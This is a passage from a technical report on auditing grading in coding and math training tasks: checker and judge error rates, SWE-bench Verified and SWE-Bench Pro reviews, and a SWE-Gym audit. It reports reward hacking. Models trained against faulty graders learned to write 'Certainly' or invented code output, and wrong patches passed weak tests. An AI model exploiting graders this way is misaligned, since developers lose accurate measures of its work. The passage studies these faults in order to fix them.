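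A developer can use this arrangement as the grader. Xu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that re-examines only the answers that the checker rejects, which increased the resources needed for training by 6%. Because the pair accepts any answer that either grader accepts, it rejects fewer correct answers but can accept more wrong ones. If the graders' errors were independent, adding a judge with the MATH-500 error rates above would cut false negatives from 10.4% to 1.7% and raise false positives from zero to 33.6%. The arrangement therefore needs a much more accurate judge. Chen and colleagues avoid the extra false positives during training by using only the rule-based checker for rewards and keeping the judge for final scores.

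### Turning disagreement into a task filter

Liu and colleagues sorted more than 1.3 million model responses by a series of votes:

1. Three Qwen2.5 models of different sizes judged each response without reasoning first. For several mathematics datasets, Math-Verify also voted.
2. Where these graders disagreed, a larger model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the response several times with different prompts and with reasoning.
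3. Where those verdicts still differed, people decided.

The reviewers also had a third label, "invalid", for cases where the fault lay outside the model's reasoning. It covered ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers, and responses that broke off or repeated themselves. The label helps filter tasks because a forced choice between correct and incorrect hides bad questions. But it mixes faults in the task with faults in the response, and developers should separate them because only faults in the task are a reason to drop it.

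Liu and colleagues used this procedure to build a test set for graders, so they discarded the responses on which the small judges agreed. A developer filtering training tasks would keep those responses and put the effort into the disputed ones, which are hard to grade. On the final test set, the three Qwen2.5 models were right 57% to 64% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A judge's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on disputed responses, where the developer needs it.

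The threshold for flagging a task should allow for occasional grading mistakes. If a checker and a judge each err independently on 5% of attempts, they disagree on 9.5% of them. A filter that flags a task for any disagreement in eight attempts would then flag 55% of sound tasks. Requiring at least three disagreements reduces this to 3%, and the filter still flags 88% of tasks on which the policy succeeds half the time and the checker rejects every correct attempt.

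In practice, grader errors cluster by task. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a grader's failures on eight attempts at the same problem, though shared difficulty may explain part of it. Clustering makes bad tasks easier to filter out, because most tasks show no disagreement and a few show a lot. Correlation between graders makes bad tasks harder to find, because graders that make the same error don't disagree.

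If the checker rejects an answer that the model judge accepts, the developer can first normalise spaces, punctuation and notation and score the attempts again, which may resolve many disputes without human review. If the checker accepts an answer that the judge rejects, the developer should check whether its tolerances are too loose. People should review the tasks that remain in dispute between different judges or prompts, as well as a random sample of tasks on which all graders agree, in case the graders share an error.

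Dropping every disputed task takes less work, but it leaves tasks whose answers are easy to check. Xu and colleagues compared training on DeepScaleR problems of this kind, which have plain numerical or similarly simple answers, with training on Big-Math problems that the checker often misgrades. They also built HardVerify-Math, a test of 250 questions whose answers are hard to check, and used model judges to score the models' answers. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B after training.

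| Training problems | Grader in training | HardVerify-Math | MATH-500 | AMC | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | rule-based checker | 53.0% | 72.6% | 38.6% | 32.5% |
| Hard to check | rule-based checker | 58.6% | 72.4% | 44.6% | 31.7% |
| Hard to check | checker plus small judge | 68.7% | 73.4% | 43.4% | 32.4% |

The model trained on easily checked problems did worst on questions whose answers are hard to check, and about as well as the others on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems. A second model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gave the same ranking on HardVerify-Math, with scores of 55.8%, 62.7% and 69.1%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of easy checking, because the two training sets come from different sources and half of the HardVerify-Math questions come from Big-Math. The bottom two rows give a better comparison because only the grader differs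 between them. In those rows, correcting the checker's errors raised the score by about ten points on hard-to-check questions and made little difference elsewhere.

A filter that drops tasks on which graders disagree may remove the hardest ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a result in which a model judge without a reference answer rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest quarter.

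### Running the tests that a judge approved

Developers can check a judge's verdict about code by running the code. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) tried to repair 11 SWE-bench Verified tasks whose tests were too weak. A model wrote additional tests meant to reject known wrong patches. A judge then read each new test and decided, by a majority of three samples, whether it would catch the wrong patch. Based on the judge's verdicts, 10 of the 11 tasks counted as repaired.

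Rajan then ran eight of the 24 tests that the judge had approved. Six failed on the gold patch, one worked as intended, and the test runner couldn't load the other. One failing test, for the web framework Django, expected a function named `escape` to turn HTML codes into ordinary characters, but the function does the reverse. Another passed the same argument twice and crashed. The judge had correctly described what the tests would check if they ran, but missed that some tests couldn't run and others contradicted the software. Taking three votes didn't catch these errors, since all three came from the same model reading the same code.

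The remedy was a gate that runs each new test on the gold patch and sends only passing tests to the judge. If a test fails, the model has to write another. In a fresh run with this gate, 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result failed on the gold patch, and 9 of the 11 tasks counted as repaired after retries. The judge never saw those 65 tests, so they measure how often the model writes bad tests. Only the earlier sample, in which six of eight tests failed, measures how often the judge approves bad tests, and it is small. Rajan also estimates that the gate without retries would have left only 3 tasks repaired, but this is doubtful because the estimate applies the count of 65 failures in 105 tests to the earlier run, which produced only 87 tests.

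The gate checks only that a new test passes on the gold patch. To be useful, the test must also fail on the wrong patch, and the gated run still relied on the judge's reading to determine that. Running every new test on both patches, as Rajan did for the sample of eight, would check this directly.

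## Expert review of tasks

The best-documented expert review of tasks is the screening that produced SWE-bench Verified, in which 93 developers with Python experience rated 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). OpenAI wanted the tasks for testing models, but training tasks made from GitHub issues have the same faults.

### From ratings to a decision

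The questionnaire, OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*, took each reviewer through a task in this order:

1. Open the original pull request and become familiar with the change and the code around it.
2. Read the issue and rate how clearly it specifies the task.
3. Study the gold patch and the tests, and rate whether the tests would accept every reasonable solution.
4. Estimate how long an experienced engineer would need, and report any other major problem.

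Reviewers had to explain each of the two ratings in writing. The scales ran from 0 to 3:

| Rating | Issue | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Clear about what a solution requires | Accept all correct solutions |
| 1 | Leaves gaps, but has a sensible interpretation | May reject some unusual solutions |
| 2 | Vague about what a solution would look like | May reject perfectly reasonable solutions |
| 3 | Almost impossible to understand without more information | Too narrow or too broad, or aimed at something else |

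One of the questionnaire's examples of a 3 for tests comes from the machine-learning library scikit-learn. The issue reports that a function ignores its `copy` argument. The test requires a warning that the argument will be removed, in wording the developers agreed on while discussing the pull request.

Three people rated each task separately. OpenAI dropped a task if any of them gave the issue or the tests a 2 or 3, or reported another major problem. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for their issues and 61.1% for their tests, and OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks under this rule. It then selected 500 of the roughly 540 remaining tasks, keeping as many as possible of those that would take over an hour and choosing the rest at random.

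OpenAI acknowledges that this rule removes too many tasks, as is common when a single objection is enough to drop a task. The rule also favours short tasks. About 22% of the original tasks were estimated to take over an hour, compared with 9% of the final set. By these figures, about 12% of the longer tasks were kept, compared with about 37% of the shorter ones. Longer tasks have more details to object to, so applying this rule to a training pool also makes the pool easier.

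The screening removed many faulty tasks. With the best agent software, GPT-4o solved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of the new set. Scores also rose among tasks with similar time estimates, so the shift toward shorter tasks doesn't explain the whole gain. *Multi-SWE-bench* used the same guidelines, with 68 reviewers and a separate team of 14 engineers who checked their work. It kept 1,632 of 2,456 tasks, about two thirds, whereas OpenAI kept less than one third. The difference may come from the projects or from how strictly the teams applied the ratings.

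### The audit of the tasks that models failed

By early 2026, the best scores on SWE-bench Verified had reached about 80% and were rising slowly. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review, which covered the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The review found material faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

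In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced details of one implementation. In another 18.8%, they checked behaviour that the statement didn't mention, and a further 5.1% had other faults. One task from the code checker pylint has a test that imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue. The 2024 questionnaire included a warning to reviewers about this fault, but all three original reviewers must have given the tests a 0 or 1, because the worst rating counted. Another task, from the mathematics library SymPy, has tests for three issues, but its statement describes only one.

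The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited tasks. If the verdicts are right, at least 82 of the 500 tasks (16.4%) are faulty, but the audit did not cover the other 362. Tests that reject correct solutions make models fail, so these faults should be more common in the audited tasks than in the rest. Tests that accept wrong solutions let models pass, so an audit of failures will mostly miss them. A model can also pass a faulty task because it remembers the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in its reasoning on one of them, it mentioned an unstated parameter that it associated with a particular Django release.

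Extrapolating from a sample of failed tasks can underestimate how many tasks are faulty. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved, and judged 14 invalid. They applied this rate to the other unsolved tasks and to those that only one or two systems had solved, and estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark was faulty. OpenAI's reviewers later found more faulty tasks among the 138 alone than this estimate gave for the whole benchmark.

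Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, had two model judges review all 500 tasks, reading only the statement and the tests. Both judges flagged 117 tasks (23%) for tests that demand unstated details. They flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 systems had solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% of the systems had solved. On tasks already known to be faulty or sound, the pair caught 89% of the faulty ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. These were clear cases, so the error rates may be higher on the rest of the benchmark.

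| Review | Tasks examined | Judged faulty | Share of examined tasks | Share of whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain, SWE-bench Verified | 40 unsolved tasks | 14 | 35% | at least 2.8% |
| OpenAI, SWE-bench Verified | 138 tasks that o3 did not consistently solve | 82 | 59.4% | at least 16.4% |
| Aggarwal and Hu, SWE-bench Verified | all 500 | 117 | 23% | 23% |

Three independent reviewers should have caught more faulty tasks. If half of the 1,699 original tasks were faulty, and a sixth of the tasks that passed review still were, then each reviewer must have missed nearly half of the faults, or the reviewers tended to miss the same ones. Different standards may also explain part of the gap, because the 2024 rules allowed tests that reject "some unusual solutions".

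### SWE-Bench Pro and its repair

SWE-Bench Pro was an attempt to prevent unstated requirements. Each task statement includes human-written requirements and describes the interfaces the solution must provide. OpenAI recommended it in February 2026 as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit that led the company to withdraw this recommendation in July.

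An automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two ways. In the first review, agents that could run the tests investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). In the second, five engineers examined each task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI summarizes these results as about 30% of the benchmark being broken. The 445 unflagged tasks are counted as sound in both percentages, although neither review covered them.

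In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired the benchmark. After earlier rounds of corrections, they used two model audits to find the remaining faults. In the first, an agent compared each task's statement with its tests and reference solution without running anything, and a human auditor reviewed the findings. This audit flagged 161 tasks. In the second, four agent setups attempted every task, and a model judged whether the agent or the task was at fault for each failure. This audit flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which the first had missed.

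Engineers then checked every claim about the 200 flagged tasks and cited the line that supported their decision. They could clarify a task's statement but did not rewrite its tests to match. For each repair, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution wrote a solution from the new statement. The repair went into the benchmark only if that solution passed the hidden tests. Of the flagged tasks, Dan and colleagues removed 89, repaired 68 and left 43 unchanged.

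A final review of the whole set led to many more edits. In total, the team repaired 391 of the original 731 tasks and removed 89. The table counts each of these 480 tasks once, under its main fault.

| Fault | Example | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated requirement | The test expects the name `Sample`, but an agent that follows the statement reports `Sample.app` | 119 | 22 |
| Contradiction | The statement specifies one type of argument and the test passes another | 10 | 5 |
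| Leaked solution | The statement tells the agent which block of code to change | 18 | 4 |
| Insufficient tests | A cache that never stores anything passes | 1 | 33 |
| Faulty grading setup or environment | An unrelated failure in the same test file fails a correct patch | 228 | 19 |
| Other | Rewording that corrects no fault | 15 | 6 |

Almost half of the 480 tasks had no wrong statements or tests and only needed changes to the files that run the tests and read the results. The first four rows contain 212 tasks, or 29% of the benchmark. This is close to OpenAI's estimate, although the two teams used different categories.

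At least one leading system solves each of the 642 tasks in the new version, and the best system solves 99.4%. This is good evidence that the tasks are now solvable, but little evidence that the tests are strict enough. The second model audit examined only failures, so it could not find tests that accept wrong solutions. Dan and colleagues list 34 tasks with insufficient tests. OpenAI's engineers named insufficient tests as the most common fault in 9.4% of the original benchmark's tasks, or about 69, while OpenAI's agent review put the figure at 4.1%.

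### Why reviewers miss faults

The 2024 reviewers opened the pull request before they rated the issue. Someone who knows the solution may find a vague issue clear, or may think the original developers' choices were obvious. The questionnaire asked reviewers to imagine working from the issue alone, but that is hard after reading the answer. OpenAI's engineers also saw the reference solution when they reviewed SWE-Bench Pro. The blind solutions in the V2 project avoid this problem.

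There is little direct evidence of how much the order matters. Aggarwal and Hu tested the effect on their model judges by also giving them the reference solution. On 138 tasks, the share of known faults the judges caught rose from 81% to 87%, and false flags rose from 3% to 5%. Both changes are too small to distinguish from chance. The judges agreed with each other more often, which could mean that the solution clarified the task or that it steered both judges toward the same reading. Human reviewers may respond differently from models.

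Reviewers also seldom write and run an alternative solution. The questionnaire asked them to study the tests, so they had to imagine another correct patch and work out whether it would pass. Real attempts make this easier, as the 39 additional tasks in the V2 project show. Aggarwal and Hu also used existing attempts. They had a model loosen the tests their judges had flagged, and 61% of 2,186 previously rejected patches then passed. When they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the rejected patches passed. Some of the newly accepted patches may be wrong, but the difference supports the judges' flags.

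The review missed some faults because the questionnaire barely covered them. It had a full scale for tests that reject correct solutions but none for tests that accept wrong ones, which reviewers could report only under "other major issues".

Careful reading takes time and knowledge of the project. In *SPICE*, Bhatia, Oliva and colleagues (2025) estimate that the screening for SWE-bench Verified took 2,265 hours and cost over $170,000, or about 27 minutes per rating, $100 per task examined and $340 per task kept. They also used the published ratings to calculate Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement. It was 0.41 for ratings of the tests and 0.21 or 0.24 for ratings of the issues (the paper gives both figures), well below the usual minimum of about 0.67.

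Bhatia and colleagues tried to repeat the screening on 840 SWE-Gym tasks. Seven software engineering researchers spent about 882 hours over seven weeks, with two people rating each task. Their agreement was below the minimum every week. It was highest for tests in a week dominated by a project they had already discussed in detail, and lowest when they moved to one they knew less well. Switching projects could take up to two hours of preparation, and all the reviewers reported burnout. The team concluded that such work needs people who contribute to each project, and built an automated labeller instead.

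Companies that build training tasks describe a similar problem. A founder told Barber and Denain that it is hard to manage experts and check their work, but not especially hard to find them, and called quality at scale the main bottleneck. A researcher worried that contractors might have used a language model instead of verifying their tasks themselves. Interviewees said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000, and Barber and Denain cite an estimate that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during training. At that rate, a $100 review would pay for itself if it prevented one wasted task in 24. But reviewing a million tasks would cost about $100 million, and the SWE-bench Verified audit shows that many faults could remain.

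### What running the code can't settle

The best argument for expert review is that someone has to decide what a task is meant to reward. Running a patch shows whether the tests accept it, but not whether they should. Zhang and colleagues note about their own audit that someone still has to judge whether an alternative fix was reasonable after the tests have rejected it.

Brand and Denain reviewed a SWE-bench Verified task in which the issue reports a fault with negative hours, but the tests also check negative minutes. They marked the task as faulty under their deliberately strict standard, but another reviewer could expect a competent programmer to fix both. They also disagree with researchers who treat a suggested fix in an issue as a leaked solution, because real bug reports often include one. The right way to handle such tasks depends on whether the developer wants to train a model to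 find the fix or to work from realistic reports.

The V2 engineers rejected the models' claims about 45 of the 200 flagged tasks, and 26 of those claims were that the statement gave away the solution. To keep their decisions consistent, they followed the rule that the statement must mention any behaviour that the reference solution adds and a hidden test checks, but not how to implement it. Reviewers can still disagree about what counts as behaviour and what counts as implementation, but that question is narrower than whether a test is fair, and a second engineer can test the answer by trying to solve the repaired task.

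## Whether an unsolved task is hard or mislabelled: the SWE-Gym audit

When a model fails a task in all eight of its attempts, the task may be too hard for it, or the tests may reject correct solutions. Zhang and colleagues measured how often the second explanation holds by auditing SWE-Gym, which *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) describes as the first public training environment to combine real GitHub issues with preinstalled software and runnable tests. Most of the never-solved tasks in their training set had a test that rejects correct fixes. But dropping the never-solved tasks brought no clear benefit, because most of the wrong verdicts that affect the policy's training come from tasks it sometimes solves.

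### Testing each suspicious assertion

The audit covered the 2,265 tasks that remained after the researchers removed duplicates and unusable tasks. Two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, rated individual assertions rather than whole tasks. An assertion is a single check within a test, such as a line that requires a function to return 3.

The search for false negatives worked as follows:

1. Both models rated every assertion in the fail-to-pass tests. They saw the issue, the test, the gold patch and related code from the repository, but not the task's pass rate.
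2. If neither model thought that any assertion might reject a correct fix, the researchers cleared the task without running anything.
3. Otherwise, each model worked as a coding agent and wrote a witness, which is a fix that follows the issue but differs from the gold patch in the suspicious detail. The agent then ran the tests on it.
4. If the models' ratings had differed or were unsure, each model reviewed the other's witness and the two debated once. This happened on 374 tasks and cleared 171 of them.
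5. A task counted as having a false negative if a suspicious assertion rejected a witness that at least one model still considered a reasonable reading of the issue.

An assertion isn't at fault if an agent could use the repository to infer what the assertion requires. For example, it may require a name that follows the conventions in nearby code.

The models sometimes disagreed about whether a rejected witness was reasonable. On a task from the medical imaging library MONAI, the issue reports that a function mishandles arrays with no dimensions, and it demonstrates the cause with a plain integer. The test also passes an integer to the function. One model judged that the issue covers only arrays, so the test goes beyond it, while the other judged that a fix must also handle integers to resolve the issue.

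To find false positives, the researchers collected the different patches that passed in eight attempts at each task in their audited training set. Both models labelled each patch without access to the tests or the gold patch. A patch counted as a false positive only if both models labelled it incorrect and a script confirmed the fault. The script had to give the same output on the original code and on the code with the gold patch, but a different output with the suspect patch. This showed that the suspect patch broke something that used to work, so the method misses patches that break nothing but fix only part of the problem.

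The researchers repaired faulty tasks where they could, by adding the missing requirement to the task statement, and removed the rest. The remaining 1,087 tasks, including 184 repaired ones, are public as SWE-Gym-Verified. The name can mislead, because models rated every task and people checked only a sample of their verdicts.

### How reliable the verdicts are

The models judged the assertions of 2,001 tasks, and 1,091 of these tasks (55%) have a false negative by this procedure. Both models upheld the verdict on 963 of the 1,091, and only one did on the other 128. The models agreed well on which tasks contain a suspicious assertion, with a kappa of 0.80. Two models can share the same misreading, so checks from outside the procedure are more informative.

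Two of the authors labelled 105 assertions and patches without knowing the models' verdicts:

| Items | Number checked | What the two people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged assertions, never-solved tasks | 8 | both agreed with the flag on all 8 |
| Flagged assertions, sometimes-solved tasks | 37 | both agreed with the flag on 25 |
| Unflagged assertions | 30 | one objected to 3, the other to 1 |
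| Patches counted as false positives | 15 | one judged 10 incorrect, the other 12 |
| Patches that both models labelled correct | 15 | each judged 1 incorrect |

These samples are small, so a result of 25 out of 37 is compatible with a true rate from 51% to 80%. The models may have been too strict about perhaps a third of the assertions they flagged on sometimes-solved tasks, while the few flags checked on never-solved tasks were all confirmed.

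A second set of human labels comes from *PAIChecker* (Wang, Xu and He, 2026), a system that detects pull requests that don't match their issues. Annotators labelled SWE-Gym tasks by hand to evaluate it. The audit found a false negative on 82% of the 726 tasks that the annotators marked as having tests or a patch that went beyond the issue, and on 37% of 1,149 others. The audit and the annotators agree less on sometimes-solved tasks, where the figures are 46% and 25%. Some disagreement is expected, because the annotators labelled each task as a whole.

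The repairs provide a check that doesn't depend on anyone's labels. After the researchers repaired 154 tasks, the model they planned to train passed an average of 2.1 more attempts out of eight per task. The average stayed the same on 92 tasks that they remeasured without changing, so regression to the mean is an unlikely explanation. But an added requirement can also make a task easier. On one DVC task, the repair had to name the function that the test calls, which tells the agent where the fix belongs, and passes rose from zero to seven.

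The audit cost at least $1.30 per task in model use, compared with an estimated $100 or so per task for the human review behind SWE-bench Verified. A single model's initial rating might be a good enough and cheaper substitute. Claude's initial rating matches the final verdict on 91% of tasks and GPT's on 95%, although some of that agreement is automatic because the final verdicts build on those ratings. Nobody has tested whether training on tasks selected by a single rating works as well as training on tasks selected by the full audit.

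### Where the errors lie

The researchers measured each task's difficulty by having Qwen3.5-9B, the model they would train, attempt it eight times. Their original training set has 512 tasks and excludes those the model always solved. The model never solved 77 of the 512 and sometimes solved the other 435. The audit found that 57 of the 77 never-solved tasks (74%) were mislabelled, compared with 85 of the 435 sometimes-solved ones (20%). The table shows how these shares change under other definitions.

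| What counts as mislabelled | Never solved | Sometimes solved |
|---|---|---|
| A false negative that the researchers could not repair | 74% | 20% |
| The same, if both models upheld the verdict | 68% | 13% |
| Any false negative, including repaired tasks | 83% | 28% |
| As in the first row, among tasks with one fail-to-pass test | 62% | 12% |
| As in the first row, among tasks with four or more | 83% | 32% |
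| Marked by *PAIChecker*'s human annotators (larger pool) | 61% | 21% |

The rows for the number of tests show that the gap is just as wide among tasks with a single test, so test count does not explain it. Test count could have linked difficulty to errors because a task with many tests is harder to pass and has more places for a faulty assertion. The gap also does not depend on accepting every verdict. If a third of the verdicts on sometimes-solved tasks are wrong, as the human check suggests, the share of those tasks with errors falls from 20% to about 13%.

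The pass-rate formula predicts this gap, because a test that rejects nearly every correct fix keeps the pass rate near zero. More attempts only partly separate hard tasks from mislabelled ones. The researchers made 16 further attempts, with a larger budget, at never-solved tasks in the pool they had drawn the training set from. Of the tasks that stayed unsolved, 79% were mislabelled, compared with 34% of those the model solved at least once.

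Other collections show the same pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, Wang and colleagues found a mismatch between the issue and the pull request in 14 of the 34 tasks (41%) that none of 131 agents had solved, but in only 5.7% of those that more than 100 agents had solved. People had already screened these tasks, which may explain why the 41% figure is lower than in SWE-Gym. The result also fits OpenAI's audit of the tasks that its o3 model often failed.

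Of 1,854 passing patches, 26% met the strict definition of a false positive. Claude and GPT agreed that another 37% were correct, and the remaining 37% were undetermined. The share of false positives was between 19% and 36% at every level of difficulty, so passing patches are no more reliable on tasks with a high pass rate. The 26% figure is less certain than the false-negative figures because the two models often disagreed about patches (kappa 0.50). Claude labelled 705 of them incorrect and GPT labelled 1,088. The true share could be lower than 26%, because the two human checkers rejected three to five of the 15 verdicts they saw. It could also be much higher, because the strict definition excludes incomplete fixes.

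### Which errors influence training

A mislabelled task affects a GRPO update only if its group is mixed. Zhang and colleagues trained the model three times on the original set and counted where the mixed groups came from.

| Tasks in the original set | Share of tasks | Mixed groups | Share of mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled, never solved | 11.1% | 21 | 0.9% |
| Mislabelled, sometimes solved | 16.6% | 461 | 19.5% |
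| All others | 72.3% | 1,883 | 79.6% |

The never-solved mislabelled tasks mostly waste compute. Even as the policy improved elsewhere, it earned a reward on 0.8% of its attempts at them, compared with 7.6% of its attempts at the never-solved tasks that had passed the audit.

The few rewards on mislabelled tasks can also reinforce the wrong behaviour. One issue in the moto project is a request to make a function return long lists in pages, but a test requires the same change in a second function that isn't mentioned in the issue. Of 40 attempts during training, 30 failed only the second function's test. The only attempt that passed was also the only one that changed code outside the request.

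Sometimes-solved tasks have more influence because some attempts happen to satisfy the faulty assertion. The clearest case is the pandas task that required an exact deprecation warning. The policy attempted it in six groups across two of the runs. Eight attempts reproduced the original project's sentence and earned the reward, while 15 others failed only that test. When the researchers removed the wording check, 11 of those 15 passed. The policy may have memorized the sentence from earlier training on pandas code, or produced it because such warnings follow a formula.

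The researchers repeated this test on the 20 sometimes-solved tasks where they could switch off every flagged assertion, and 153 of 515 failed attempts then passed. Of the 49 mixed groups on these tasks, 26 contained such an attempt. In the other 23, every failed attempt they could test also failed for another reason, so those updates may have been sound. If the same proportion holds for the rest of the mislabelled tasks, about a tenth of all mixed groups in the original set contained an attempt that was penalised for missing an unstated requirement. That is about half of the 19.5% figure.

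A filter that drops never-solved tasks would remove 40% of the mislabelled tasks from this set, but only 4% of the mixed groups that come from mislabelled tasks. The first figure would be higher on an unprocessed collection, because the researchers limited never-solved tasks to 15% of the training set, whereas they make up 54% of the pool. By the audit's rates, those tasks account for about four fifths of all mislabelled tasks in the pool. Dropping them would sharply reduce the collection's error rate but hardly change what the policy learns from.

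### Training on the audited tasks

Zhang and colleagues then compared four training sets of 512 tasks each:

- The original set has the 77 never-solved and 435 sometimes-solved tasks described above.
- The filtered set replaces the 77 never-solved tasks with more sometimes-solved ones from the same pool.
- The audited set comes from SWE-Gym-Verified and has nearly the same mix of difficulty as the original set. The two sets share 314 tasks.
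- The last set is the audited set with 493 new tests on 143 of its tasks, which the researchers made from the scripts that had exposed false positives.

They trained Qwen3.5-9B three times on each set, with 80 updates per run and eight attempts in each group. They chose each run's best checkpoint using 100 separate tasks, then tested it on 397 other tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 638 from the repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro. The table shows the average scores and standard deviations across the three runs.

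| Training set | Mixed groups | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 57.2% | 53.8% | – |
| Original | 61.6% | 60.2% ± 2.1 | 53.5% ± 2.1 | +1.4 |
| Filtered | 70.8% | 61.3% ± 2.1 | 51.4% ± 3.0 | +0.9 |
| Audited | 65.9% | 62.6% ± 1.1 | 56.2% ± 1.3 | +3.9 |
| Audited, with added tests | not given | 62.6% ± 1.0 | 57.3% ± 3.7 | +4.5 |

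The filtered set produced the most mixed groups because it had no tasks with an initial pass rate of zero. The share of groups in which every attempt failed dropped from 20.7% to 8.3%. But the filtered set's 97 mislabelled tasks supplied 19.9% of its mixed groups, almost the same share as in the original set. The filter therefore gave the policy more updates without making the rewards more accurate. It also removed the hard tasks with sound tests. In the audited set, never-solved tasks supplied 6.9% of the mixed groups.

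This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because most of the additional mixed groups came from tasks with no known false negative, and those groups might have been expected to help a little. Singh and colleagues also found that more mixed groups often brought no gain on mathematics problems where wrong labels were not the issue. Chance matters too, since one of the three runs on the filtered set ended 5.7 points below the starting model on SWE-Bench Pro. Without that run, the filtered set's average gain would be 2.3 points, more than the original set's. The experiment therefore doesn't show that pass-rate filtering is useless. It gives better evidence that filtering works less well than the audit, because the audited set stays at least 1.6 points ahead on average whichever single run is left out.

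The audited set beats the original by 2.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 on SWE-Bench Pro. The runs' scores overlap on each benchmark, but all three audited runs beat all three original runs when each run's two scores are averaged. If the sets were equally good, this would happen by chance one time in twenty. The evidence for a gain of this size is suggestive, and replication with more runs would help.

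How long the model trains also affects the comparison. On the 100 tasks used to choose checkpoints, the average score from training on the original set peaked at 52.5% after 30 updates and fell to 48.0% by the end, while training on the audited set ended at 53.0%. The researchers chose the best checkpoint of each run, so the benchmark scores reflect the original set near its peak. A developer who trained for all 80 updates would probably lose more by using the original set.

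Even if the gain is real, the experiment can't show which of the audit's changes caused it. The audit removed mislabelled tasks, supplied hard tasks whose reward the policy could earn, and repaired 42 statements. The original set was also cleaner than a typical collection because the researchers had already excluded defective pull requests and vague issues, so the measured gain could be smaller than the benefit of auditing raw data. All the results come from one model, one agent program and one collection.

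### Why the added tests made little difference

On the tasks with new tests, the policy's training reward was about 13 points lower than without them, either because the policy was doing worse or because the tests were stricter. To find out which, the researchers applied the new tests to patches from two runs that had trained without them, and the reward fell by about as much. Training with the new tests had therefore raised the policy's pass rate on them by only 0.4 points compared with one run and 1.8 compared with the other.

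The benchmark scores didn't change detectably either. The higher average on SWE-Bench Pro depends on one run that gained 7.8 points. Another likely benefit is that the policy writes fewer wrong patches that pass the tests, but the benchmarks couldn't have measured this because their own tests accept some of those patches.

The intervention was weak because the new tests caught only about a quarter of the false positives in a sample from training. The researchers required each new test to accept a correct patch other than the gold patch, and many tasks got no new test because they had no such patch.

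Experiments with artificial grader errors suggest that false positives do more harm than false negatives. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers with deliberately faulty graders. When the grader rejected correct answers in a common format, the models learned to avoid that format and eventually did about as well as with a sound grader. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", they learned to write code followed by invented output, and their true accuracy fell almost to zero. When the accepted word was "Certainly", they learned to put it at the start of their answers, and their accuracy stalled at a middling level.

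In each of these experiments, one fault applied to every problem, so a model could learn a single habit that avoided or exploited it. SWE-Gym's faults vary from task to task, so no single habit satisfies all the unstated requirements, which may be why false negatives there do more than delay learning. The regressions that its tests miss also have little in common, so rewarding solutions that contain them may teach no particular shortcut. False positives would be more dangerous if the same exploit worked on many tasks.

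### Results from other collections

Two other studies report gains from filtering by the quality of the tests and statements. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) built an agent that explores a task's environment and reads its tests. The agent then rates how clear the statement is and whether the tests match it, are stricter than it or are more lenient. On tasks that people had labelled, the best version scored 81% for the match between statement and tests and 91% for clarity, measured by F1 (which combines missed cases and false alarms). One of the paper's examples has a five-word statement about deleting a dataset and a test that requires a message containing a typo.

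The agent gave low ratings far more often to tasks that an internal Qwen model never solved than to tasks the model usually solved, which supports Zhang and colleagues' main finding. Training on the tasks the agent approved raised scores on SWE-Bench Pro and on a multilingual version of SWE-bench, but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified. This is consistent with the poor result for pass-rate filtering, because the agent judged the tests rather than the model's success on them. But removing low-rated tasks also removes many unsolved ones, which makes the pool easier. The comparison in *The Verification Horizon* was not matched for difficulty, unlike the SWE-Gym experiment, so easier tasks may account for some of the gain.

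*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a method closer to that of the SWE-Gym audit. The study began with 17,861 tasks from three collections, all of which had passed the fail-before, pass-after check. For each task, an agent wrote a plausible but wrong patch and a correct patch that differed from the gold patch, then scored both with the training grader. The grader gave full reward to the wrong patch on 30% of the tasks and rejected the correct one on 18%. In the most extreme case, the task requires a function that inverts black-and-white images, but the test calls the function without checking the result, so a patch that returns the image unchanged passes.

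These percentages can't be compared with SWE-Gym's 55%, because the agent gave each task one main verdict and rewrote the issue for another 1,233 tasks instead of counting them as faulty. The agent kept 7,500 tasks, including the rewritten ones.

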